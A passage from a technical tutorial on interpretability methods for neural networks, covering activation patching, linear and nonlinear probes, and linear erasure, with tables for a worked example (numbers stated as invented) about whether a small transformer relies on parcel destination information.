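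This comparison flags the MLP case in GPT-2 but not the toy network, where (1, 1, 0) has the same effect as the whole state. A larger effect than the whole state's also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that they considered faithful to the model's computation, and it reduced the preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. The comparison works best alongside a check for coordinates or units that are active only after the edit.

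### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A 12-block transformer reads prompts about parcels and answers with one of the four price codes described above, with 98% accuracy. A researcher wants to know whether the model relies on the destination, and plans to use linear erasure to remove the destination information from the residual stream after block 6. All prompts have the same length, and A and B use different words at every position where they can differ.

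| Site | Test | Expected | Measured | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 6's MLP, all tokens | Copy from B into A | B's logits | Off by up to 5.2 | The skip connection bypasses the site |
| Stream after block 6, last token | Copy from B into A | B's logits | Off by up to 2.7 | Other tokens still carry information from A |
| Stream after block 6, all tokens | Copy from B into A | B's logits | Off by 0.00001 | The sites form a cut |
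| Same site, after linear erasure | New linear probe | 50% | 50% | No linear trace |
| Same site, after linear erasure | New nonlinear probe | 50% | 91% | A nonlinear trace remains |
| Stream after block 8, same edit | New linear probe | 50% | 77% | Later blocks have decoded the trace |
| Output, same edit | Accuracy on price codes | 50% | 71% | The model still uses the destination |

The first three rows establish which sites to edit, so the remaining failures must come from the edit itself. Because the researcher only needs a test, they can use a more thorough edit at the same cut instead of moving the edit to another layer, which might also reduce the leak. For each parcel, the new edit replaces the whole stream after block 6 with the stream from a randomly chosen parcel of the same weight. The state then contains no information about the real destination, because the two parcels share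 only their weight, and weight and destination are independent here.

| Site | Test | Expected | Measured | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after blocks 6, 8 and 12 | New linear and nonlinear probes | 50% | 49% to 51% | No trace of the destination |
| Output | Accuracy on price codes | 50% | 50% | The destination no longer helps |
| Output | Share of answers with the right weight | About 98% | 98% | The information about weight is intact |
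| Stream after block 6, all tokens | Move only part of the way to the new state | Gradual fall from 98% to 50% | Gradual fall | No sudden breakdown |
| Stream after block 6, all tokens | Random changes of equal length | About 98% | 96% | General damage doesn't explain the drop |

Moving one state part of the way toward another creates a mixture that may never occur naturally, so the researcher gives that row less weight. At full strength, every state comes from a real prompt, and the fall from 98% to 50% shows that the model relies on the destination.
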